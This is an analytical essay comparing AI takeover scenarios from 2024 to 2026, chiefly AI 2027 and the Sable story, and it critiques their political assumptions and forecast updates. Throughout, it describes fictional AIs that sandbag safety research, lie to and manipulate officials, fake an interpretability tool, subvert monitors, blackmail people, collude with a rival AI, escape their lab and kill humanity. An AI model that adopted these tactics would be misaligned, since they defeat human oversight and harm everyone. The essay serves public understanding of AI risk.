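# How AI takeover scenarios of 2024 and 2025 get from one lab to governments and economies

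## The scenarios and how they were written

A takeover scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI systems could come to hold power that humans cannot take back. These scenarios involve two kinds of AI that nobody had built when the first scenarios appeared: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. People had argued for years that such systems might slip out of human control, but few had written out who would do what, in which month and with which computers. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the best-known scenario, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this gap was the reason for writing it. A concrete scenario lets readers who disagree point to the step that seems wrong.

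### Why the stories start inside a company

The threat in these scenarios is usually a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly detailed account of how a company could end up with one. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, writes a document of goals and rules and trains its models to follow it. But training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores, and nobody can inspect the finished network to see what its goals are. Graders can verify honesty only on a fairly narrow range of questions; on the rest, a claim that merely looks honest scores as well as one that is. In the story, the resulting system makes success at its tasks its goal and treats the rules as a nuisance, much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulation.

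Agent-2, OpenBrain's model of January 2027, is mostly aligned but tends to tell people what they want to hear. Agent-3 is misaligned but does not work against the company. Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, recognises that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and schemes to further its own. The takeover plot needs a model like Agent-4, but the authors were far from sure of the details. Lifland told AXRP that the particular goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

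The other basic concept is internal deployment, the use of an AI inside the company that built it, before or without public release. In *AI 2027* the main internal job is AI research itself, because a company that automates its own research can advance faster than its rivals. *AI 2027* measures this effect with a multiplier. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, which means that a week of work on algorithms yields as much progress as a week and a half would without AI. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed, but the multiplier is only about 50. Ideas are now easy to produce, but testing them takes computing power, which OpenBrain has in limited supply. Even so, OpenBrain makes a year of progress every week, and its human staff can barely follow.

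An AI in that position has good reason to stay where it is. Lifland argued on AXRP that the leading companies control most of the world's advanced chips, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the systems still inside them, and each new hiding place would make discovery more likely. If the AI stays, it works on the company's biggest computers, earns the trust of managers and officials, and helps to design the next AI system. Lifland allowed that escape might be the better choice for an AI that could not pass its goals on to the next model, because it would lose by waiting.

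The argument also depends on one company having a clear lead, and *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that if three companies were equally advanced, an AI that captured one of them might influence only a third of the government. Lifland wasn't sure, because officials might well settle on a single company to trust, and a small lead could matter a lot when progress is that fast.

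### Situational Awareness brings in the state

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page essay arguing that AGI was only a few years off. He says in the front matter that the essay draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

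The essay added a role for the state, though it is not strictly a takeover scenario, since Aschenbrenner told no story in which a misaligned AI wins. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that after a few more big jumps in capability the US government would take charge and the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (quotation marks in the original). The chapter summaries on the site of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) put some form of government AGI project in 2027 or 2028. The reasoning is that superintelligence would confer a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no startup could handle it.

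This matters for a takeover story because, if the state intervenes in the leading lab, whatever already dominates the lab has a short path to the state. *AI 2027* includes a similar intervention. Its White House draws up a plan to seize trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

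*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checked the essay against events up to May 21, 2026, found that most of its predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. Its political predictions did much worse, and the labs had not merged. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) found the same split in *AI 2027*. The technical forecasts are roughly on track, but China has not centralised its AI companies, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. Two works are a small sample, but the route from a lab to a government consists mostly of political steps, the kind these forecasters have tended to get wrong.

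### How the authors made AI 2027

*AI 2027* began as a sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that anticipated a good deal of what followed in AI. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, which limited what Kokotajlo could publish, and the promised sequel did not appear. After publicly breaking with the company in mid-2024, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to produce it.

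Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record, wrote a first draft of the scenario in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined around mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The scenario came out in April 2025.

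The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped this draft and wrote the scenario again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies or AIs and decide how each would respond to events. They also used feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. The exercises provide some check on the political chapters, though someone playing a president doesn't face the pressures a real one does.

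*AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that it makes no recommendations. A forecaster who always picks the most likely next event will write a story that is too calm. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something drastic happens. Leaving it out is the right call in any given month, but over two years at least one such event is slightly more likely than not. *AI 2027* therefore tries to get the broad shape right (the speed, the misalignment and the government's involvement) and fills in details that its writers knew were individually unlikely. Lifland later thought they had probably included too few shocks.

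The story has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the suspect AI and humanity dies. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain withdraws it and humans keep control. The team wrote the race ending first, without aiming at any particular outcome. They added the other to show how things might go well from roughly the same start, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. For a while they tried to write a hopeful branch in which people had plenty of time to fix the problem, but they couldn't find a believable one. In the published version, a few months happen to be enough. The race ending is also open to doubt. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50%, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources.

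### The scenarios side by side

Most of the detailed stories date from 2025, though Aschenbrenner's essay was the main forerunner in 2024. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a story about an AI called Sable that secretly escapes from its company. Other writers that year described people gradually losing control, or a small group using AI to seize it, instead of a single scheming AI.

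| Scenario | Offered as | First stage | Routes outward | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Forecast and call to action | A leading US lab nears AGI | The government takes the helm; the labs merge | A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, outcome open |
| *AI 2027*, race ending, April 2025 | Forecast | A misaligned AI does the lab's research and designs its successor | Advice to officials, persuasion, special economic zones (areas where ordinary rules are waived), a deal with China's AI | The AI kills humanity in 2030 |
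| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, April 2025 | Hopeful branch of the same forecast | The lab withdraws the suspect AI | A safer successor advises the government; a deal with China | Humans keep control, with much of it in few hands |
| The Sable story, 2025 | Illustration inside a warning | A company's new AI conceals its aims | Secret escape | Humanity dies |
| Gradual and human-led accounts, 2025 | Warnings | Many organisations hand work to AI | Institutions stop needing people, or a few people use AI to seize power | Most humans lose their say |

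The table leaves out some scenarios, including one by Steven Veld in which an AI deliberately lets China steal it. The *AI 2027* team offered prizes for rival scenarios and received some, though Lifland found them less exciting than hoped.

### Why 2027, and the forecast update of November 2026

The title AI 2027 misled many readers. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (the mode), but their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. A median falls later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Lifland expects growth in chips and research staff to slow sharply in the 2030s, so if AGI does not arrive fairly soon, it could take much longer. Those late years push back the median without changing the mode. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when the writing began and had moved to 2028 by publication,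 when Lifland's was around 2031. The authors kept the story's original dates because changing them would have required a lot of rewriting.

The year came partly from intuition and partly from a trend. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models: the length of coding task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The authors asked when that horizon would be long enough for AI to take over coding completely. The answer depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. Suppose each doubling needs 90% of the extra input that the previous one needed, where input is measured in orders of magnitude of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. Then an infinite series of doublings needs only ten times the input of the first, so the horizon becomes infinite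 at a finite point. At 99%, the total is a hundred times the first, and the acceleration is barely noticeable in practice.

Nobody knows the true figure. The original model assigned a 45% probability to this kind of acceleration, 45% to steady exponential growth and 10% to something slower. Two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, found faults in the model, and the authors changed parts of it.

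In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives nine months after coding is fully automated. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. These dates come from estimating how long each stage would take human researchers working alone, then shortening that time to account for help from AI. AI 2027 treats a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible.

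At first, events moved more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated in February 2026 that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. By then Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, to around 2030, and Lifland's to around 2035. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly again in August.

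The large revision came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It had also guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

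All the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model has a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate.

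Others have changed their views less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but calls it a clear mistake to treat superintelligence that year as a negligible possibility. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR measured how far AI speeds up AI research, not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People with longer timelines usually disagree on the second question, because data from other fields may be slow to collect.

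The new evidence makes the first stage of the takeover stories, in which AI does most of a lab's research, look much closer than it did in the summer. But it has almost no bearing on what officials, investors or foreign governments would do next. As Nardo observes, the AI Futures Project's modelling treats the political response as an outside input.

Two scenarios from 2026 focus on politics. Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July, and Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) calls it a wish list, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China place nearly all advanced chips under mutual inspection. They raise the permitted level of AI together, then hold it for years at about the level of top human geniuses while researchers work on alignment. Fast AI-driven growth happens only in special economic zones that all parties monitor.

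*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a different warning, that Europe could slide into irrelevance because it lacks computing power and access to the best American models. The story becomes fictional only in August 2026. The factual part before that describes how the US government put pressure on a leading lab without a merger. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to give it unrestricted access to its models, and in June an executive order asked AI companies to let the government screen new models before release.

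## AI 2027: officials and investors invite the AI in

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI takes almost nothing by force until 2030. Managers, officials, generals and investors give it what it needs, each for a reason that seems sensible at the time. This makes the scenario harder to dismiss than one in which an AI escapes confinement, but it also means the scenario depends on people continuing to agree at many points where they could refuse.

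### The vote on Agent-4

By September 2027, OpenBrain's staff oversee Agent-4 roughly as a board of directors oversees a company. They see results and approve plans, but follow little of the daily work. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity. Some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic, others attack it to find holes, and others patch them. This seems natural because no human hacks as well and China has already stolen an earlier model. The main check on Agent-4 is its predecessor, Agent-3, whose copies read every line of code and report anything odd to humans.

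Agent-4 is trying to build a successor that serves its own interests, so it deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was failing on purpose. Separately, probes that pick up rough topics from a network's internal activity show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover while it works on unrelated things.

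Neither finding settles the matter, since the probes often raise false alarms. The safety team has also used deliberately misaligned models to show that current training would neither remove such scheming nor reliably reveal it, but that only proves OpenBrain couldn't tell if Agent-4 were scheming. The team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design something more transparent. Management likes the idea but worries about DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, which is two months behind. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would catch such scheming at all, so the story gives its humans a better chance than they might really get.

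In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power, considers replacing the company's chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest. Instead it expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees.

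The committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that the project now depends on a model that may be working against them. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose the American lead. The only ways to avoid that are to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or to negotiate a last-minute treaty, and both seem far-fetched. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain adds safety training and monitors the model more closely but continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

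The takeover is easier to stop at this vote than at any later point in the scenario. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, and Agent-4 doesn't yet have robots or allies in government. The six members who vote yes want a lead over China, which only Agent-4 can give them. The compromise makes it easier to vote yes because they can tell themselves they acted on the warning. OpenBrain edits its rules document and retrains the model a little, and the warning signs go away.

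This is believable committee politics, but it complicates the hope that government oversight will solve the problem. The public wanted someone to supervise OpenBrain, and the White House created a committee to do it. That committee makes officials jointly responsible for the decision to continue, and it becomes the first body outside the company's management that the next AI has to win over.

### How Agent-5 earns the committee's trust

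Agent-4's 300,000 copies now turn to designing Agent-5. OpenBrain has perhaps ten alignment researchers with access to the project. They also have many copies of Agent-3, but can't trust it to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 closely resembles research on making it follow the company's rules, so Agent-4 can do most of it openly. When staff ask for explanations, Agent-4 tells them the research is too complicated for humans, which is true of some of it. Older models flag some of its lies. The safety team writes more urgent memos, and the company ignores them as it ignored the earlier ones.

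Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November, after some debate, OpenBrain starts using the new model internally and keeps its monitoring in place, but the monitoring is now largely ineffective. Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and a company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable system, so the hopelessly outclassed Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. Agent-4 also monitors Agent-5, but it is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 even designed much of the monitoring system, and humans can't understand the code, though they can still read all of it.

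Agent-5 uses its access to the company's Slack messages and email to work out what evidence would make the committee slow down or stop, and what would encourage more trust. It then makes sure that only reassuring evidence appears. The cleverest piece is a fake interpretability tool, a program that supposedly reads what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

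In AI 2027, Agent-5 persuades the committee without much difficulty. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is still close behind. Agent-5 can also improve power plants and data centres, invent very profitable products and lobby Washington on OpenBrain's behalf. For the military, it can do weapons research and launch untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas.

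The one other way to stop is a treaty with China. DeepCent has slipped to three months behind OpenBrain, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary with their own case that AI is misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause in AI development, and most of the American public favours negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President against stopping while ahead, and he agrees.

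In AI 2027, the Americans decide in October that they can't slow down because China is only two months behind, then refuse in November because they are winning and their lead has grown to three months. These reasons are odd together, although people in a race do reason this way, guarding a small lead and then refusing to bargain away a slightly bigger one. Still, the second refusal depends on one President taking advice from the company with the most to gain, even though his public and his main rival both want to talk.

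### Why Agent-5 does not attempt a coup

In December 2027 the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. It appears on video as a charismatic avatar and works like the best employee they have ever had, but a hundred times faster. Almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day. Separate copies on extra-secure machines handle classified work, but Agent-5 has built hidden ways for them to pass on useful secrets.

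In AI 2027, a few people refuse to use Agent-5, on principle or out of habit, and rivals who use it outcompete them. This detail appears only in a footnote, but it may be the strongest part of the scenario's explanation of how Agent-5 gains influence. Officials who don't trust Agent-5 still have a reason to use it if they fear a competitor who has its help. AI 2027 relies much less on Agent-5's charm, and says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

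Agent-5 uses its position carefully, slanting its advice slightly and trading favours by telling one politician what another might want in return for support. According to AI 2027, it could plausibly launch an open coup at this point, because there is enough confusion to produce a pretext. It holds back because it might lose. Humans could probably still shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons and most of the world's physical power.

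AI 2027 explains in a footnote why Agent-5 waits instead of attempting a coup immediately. Agent-5 wants the resources of space, and it would lose only a tiny fraction of them by starting a few years later, but it could lose everything in a failed coup. Suppose, for illustration, that an immediate coup would succeed 90% of the time and a patient approach 95% of the time. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the delay reduces what Agent-5 eventually gains by less than about 5%.

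This reasoning holds only if waiting is safe. Lifland's point that an AI unable to pass on its goals loses by delaying its escape also applies to coups. In the story, Agent-5 can wait because it has already worked out how to build a next-generation system loyal to itself.

Agent-5 mostly follows the rules, so its critics have little evidence against it. It might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only when extremely sure that nobody will find out. A few people notice that its advice tends to play down arguments for actions that would harm its interests. That is weak evidence, and earlier public warnings about AI-made bioweapons and mass disinformation did not come true.

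AI 2027 says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. It gives no separate argument for the date, but the events before and after it explain the choice. In December, officials are only beginning to depend on Agent-5, and Agent-5 still fears they could turn it off. By mid-2028 it has complete control of OpenBrain's computers and has thoroughly subverted the monitoring. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and anyone with the power to shut it down would probably ask its advice first.

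In AI 2027, humans lose control well before the AI has much physical force, since mass production of robots comes only later in 2028. In the spring of that year the US Air Force could presumably still destroy OpenBrain's data centres. The scenario assumes that nobody in a position to give the order would want to, or could arrange it without Agent-5 finding out. A well-documented scandal or an unusually stubborn president might prove that wrong, so the "probably" in the scenario's sentence is an important qualification.

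### Factories, a treaty and the end of humanity

OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. According to a footnote, the safety case is correct but doesn't address the real danger, which is Agent-5's own aims. People lose their jobs, but growth and tax revenues rise sharply, and politicians advised by Agent-5 are generous to those who have lost out. The researchers who predicted disaster are ridiculed, and even many suspicious people grow less wary of Agent-5 after long conversations with it.

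Agent-5 next convinces the armed forces that China is using its own AI to develop terrifying new weapons, including an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and promises defences within months. Senior officers are uncomfortable about taking humans out of the loop but go along with it. DeepCent's model, which has agreed to work with Agent-5 against the humans on both sides, makes the same argument in Beijing.

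Both governments create special economic zones to arm faster, and let the AI plan production there. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high wages, and Agent-5 directs their work in detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month. For the moment, the governments get the security they want, the investors get their returns and the workers get their pay.

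Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, pressed Kokotajlo on this step for the New York Times. Douthat argued that even if an AI knew how to build the factories, it would need land and supply chains that humans would still control. He had written about American zoning disputes and would have bet on five to ten years between a finished design and large numbers of factories. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected it to go much faster. He asked Douthat to imagine being a president whose superintelligent advisers present well-researched forecasts that they could transform the economy in one year with the government's help, but would need ten under existing regulations. China faces the same choice in this scenario. Kokotajlo thought a president would be very sympathetic to the advisers' case.

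The forecasts come from the system that would gain from them, and the president has no adviser of similar ability to check them. The race ending also mentions no lawsuit against the special economic zones, and no state or city that refuses to host one. Congress, the courts and local governments could all have slowed things down at this point, but AI 2027 doesn't show any of them trying. The implied explanation is that Agent-5 already advises the people who would have to object.

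In September 2025, Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that investors were reluctant to spend a trillion dollars on new data centres but might risk a hundred billion. If that paid off, he said, they would spend the trillion. A company that really had superintelligence would already have repaid its backers many times over, and they would be eager to fund whatever it proposed next. On this account, competition for profit would push towards a robot economy even without China. International regulation could slow the process, but Kokotajlo didn't expect any.

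By 2029 both countries have built up new weapons and want to end the arms race. The two AIs propose replacing themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which would be designed to help America, China and everyone else flourish. Both governments accept and, under international monitoring, replace the chips that run the old systems with hardware that runs the new one. Inspectors can confirm that the old AIs have been replaced, but they can only check which system is running, and Consensus-1 secretly serves the misaligned AIs that designed it. Nobody has a way to check an AI's goals without relying on another AI, which is what it would take to prevent this.

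After that, human leaders and managers either go through the motions of their jobs or live on a generous basic income. Everyone knows that humans would lose a fight with the AI, but with each quiet week they grow more confident that there won't be one. In early 2030 the factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 asks to expand into areas where people live. With trillions of dollars at stake and the government and media already captured, it easily gets approval, the last it needs from anyone. About three months later it decides that humans are in the way, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons that it has spread unnoticed through major cities, and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

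### The slowdown ending uses the same channels

The slowdown ending starts with the same committee and the same evidence, but the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly lead to it. The matching votes are therefore a storytelling device, not a sign that the team expects a real committee to be evenly split.

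OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, so that half a million of them have to write to each other in English. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them all the same questions about their research. The versions all claim that the work is too complicated to explain, but they start to contradict each other under detailed questioning. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding its results to make its successor loyal to it, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

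Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so humans would notice any serious plotting. It makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The researchers read its reasoning to learn which training methods produce the goals they want, and by January 2028 they have an aligned model, Safer-2. In April its descendant Safer-4 is superintelligent.

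In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", little changes outside the company. By February 2028 the chief executive consults Safer-3 on most decisions, and the President consults it on geopolitics. It gives the President three options, which are to hold back and let China overtake, race for total victory, or make a deal. The President chooses to race. Even a superhuman adviser with good intentions can only advise, and a leader may pick the most dangerous option. Both countries then announce special economic zones. Forecasts in the story put robot production at a million a month by mid-2028, about half a year earlier than in the race ending. The slowdown delays the research by a few months but doesn't delay the AI's spread into the economy.

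Persuasion is part of this ending too. When the government releases a smaller version of Safer-4, the model has instructions to improve public feeling about AI, and nobody tells the public. *AI 2027* repeats some of its text in both endings, describing how copies of the AI in government manage job losses so skilfully that people are happy for machines to replace them. An ordinary voter in the autumn of 2028 would have no good way of knowing which ending was under way.

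A similar bargain with the Chinese AI takes place in July 2028, when DeepCent-2, without its government's knowledge, admits to Safer-4 that it is completely misaligned and asks what it could get for betraying China. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their relative strength, with most going to Safer-4 and its American partners. They draft a decoy treaty for the public and agree to build Consensus-1 to enforce their secret deal. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing only the decoy.

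For China's leaders, this "good" ending is quite similar to the race ending. They accept an AI that has proved useful, rely on tests that it may have sabotaged and sign a treaty that isn't what they think it is. Around 2030 their own AI systems betray them by undermining their efforts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup backed by drones removes them from power. Elections follow, so ordinary Chinese people do far better than in the race ending.

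In this ending, the Americans' AI answers to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve changes to the AI's goals, and members can read each other's conversations with it. These rules make it hard for one member to plot against the rest, but they do little to protect anyone outside the committee. The committee gives both parties equal access to AI help in the 2028 election, partly out of idealism and partly because members might otherwise expose each other. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee later hands power back to democratic institutions or keeps it indefinitely.

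Even the technical success depends on trusting AIs, which wrote most of the safety case for Safer-4 and most of the tests supporting it. If the AIs had been wrong, the alignment team would have found out too late.

An aligned AI therefore spreads through official advice, special economic zones and a treaty about as easily as a misaligned one. Rivalry and the AI's usefulness drive the process in both endings, so any doubt that officials would defer to an AI so quickly applies to the slowdown ending too. If they would, politics can't be relied on to catch a mistake later, because the outcome depends almost entirely on what OpenBrain discovers about its own model in the autumn of 2027.

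### What Kokotajlo holds firmly and loosely

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies will automate AI research first, reach superintelligence while most people are still doing their jobs much as they do today, and only then turn to factories and robots. He was most confident about this order of events, and almost as confident about the incentives. When Rodriguez suggested that lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would delay the transformation, he agreed that they would slow it "enormously", and said this was why it takes a whole year in the story. The team started from the conversion of American industry in the Second World War and assumed that superintelligent management would be faster. When Rodriguez asked whether leaders would really treat the race as a matter of national survival, Kokotajlo answered that if they didn't see it for themselves, their AIs would explain it to them.

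He was blunter with Douthat. He argued that an army of superintelligences with a year, plenty of money and no red tape could find a way to undermine nuclear deterrence, and that anyone who thought otherwise was refusing to face the facts. Most of these firm claims are conditional, because they describe what governments and companies would do once superintelligence exists.

He was much less sure of the date, and by the September interview he had pushed it back to 2029. He also gave a 30% or 40% chance that current AI methods would stall within a few years. The industrial speed-up, about five times the wartime pace, was also a guess.

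The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes another assumption of AI 2027, that a single company has a clear lead. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. With rivals that close, a vote by one company's committee would decide much less.

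Kokotajlo told Lawfare in a later interview that each step was the team's best guess at the most likely continuation, but a long sequence of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. The race ending requires people to approve or accept at least eight things: Agent-4's continued use, Agent-5's deployment, its greater autonomy, the refusal of a pause, Agent-5's role as adviser, its military role, the zones and Consensus-1. If each had an 80% chance and all were independent, the chance of all eight would be about 17%.

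The true figure could be higher, because the steps aren't independent. Officials who already rely on Agent-5 are more likely to approve its next request, and if they refuse, Agent-5 can wait and ask again. Most of the doubt is therefore about the early steps, when people still have other sources of advice. The later steps are uncertain for a different reason. AI 2027 says that its account from October 2027 on is a guess at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, and compares this to trying to predict the moves of a much stronger chess player.

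Kokotajlo called the slowdown ending an "incredibly terrifying path" on which humanity gets "quite lucky", and he did not want to defend it as a plan. But he thought a significant group of people at the AI companies were aiming for something like it, hoping to gain a lead over China and then use part of it to work on safety. His own team wants a verified slowdown like the one described in Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

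The tabletop exercises behind the scenario suggest that leaders might want such a deal sooner than the race ending implies. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in probably a majority of the exercises, participants strongly wanted some kind of agreement, including those playing the leaders of China and the United States. The usual obstacle was each side's fear that the other would hide a data centre and carry on in secret. In the race ending, by contrast, China offers unprecedented concessions and the President turns them down because he thinks he is winning. From Kokotajlo's description, the exercises lend more support to a story in which the two sides negotiate but fail to agree.

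## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the AI escapes in secret

Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gets its power from people who want something from it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, Galvanic, and has to find money, helpers and influence for itself.

The book deliberately makes escape hard for Sable. Galvanic uses other AIs to supervise its models and sets traps that tempt them to misbehave. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, a page on the book's official site, explains that a careless company might have made readers think the AI won only because the writers were cynical about AI firms.

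### What Sable does

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story begins in the near future, when Galvanic finishes training Sable, a new reasoning model. Sable has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call parallel scaling.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists changes made for a 40-minute video version and quotes the book's figures. Sable thinks for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. It thinks in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and produces more than a trillion of them. If each vector counted as one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen thousand years to think as many words.

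Galvanic gives Sable a large set of maths problems. Sable solves a few but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because revealing it would attract too much attention.

Sable then escapes from Galvanic's control without the company knowing.

Once outside, Sable gathers resources. Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025) notes that an AI could make money in many ways and pay people to do what it can't do itself. The existing example is Truth Terminal, an AI with 250,000 Twitter followers and a cryptocurrency wallet nominally worth $51 million. But Truth Terminal became rich in public, as a curiosity that people enjoyed following, so it is weaker evidence that an AI could raise money while hiding. Sable also blackmails people who get in its way.

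Yudkowsky and Soares rarely make the plot depend on one tactic. According to Raymond Arnold's *The title is reasonable* (2025), they list several things Sable could try next and suppose human precautions rule some out. Sable then probably tries all the others and sees which works best.

Sable gains influence over companies partly through its own developer, Galvanic, which always distils its successful models by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the large one. Sable interferes in this process and controls exactly how the small version, Sable-mini, turns out, so anyone who uses Sable-mini relies on an AI that Sable has shaped. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 shapes its successor in much the same way, but there the company has asked it to design the successor.

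Sable also experiments with versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field but mentally crippled so that they follow orders, and it builds one for biomedicine. Presumably it cripples them because it can't be sure that a smarter version of itself would share its goals.

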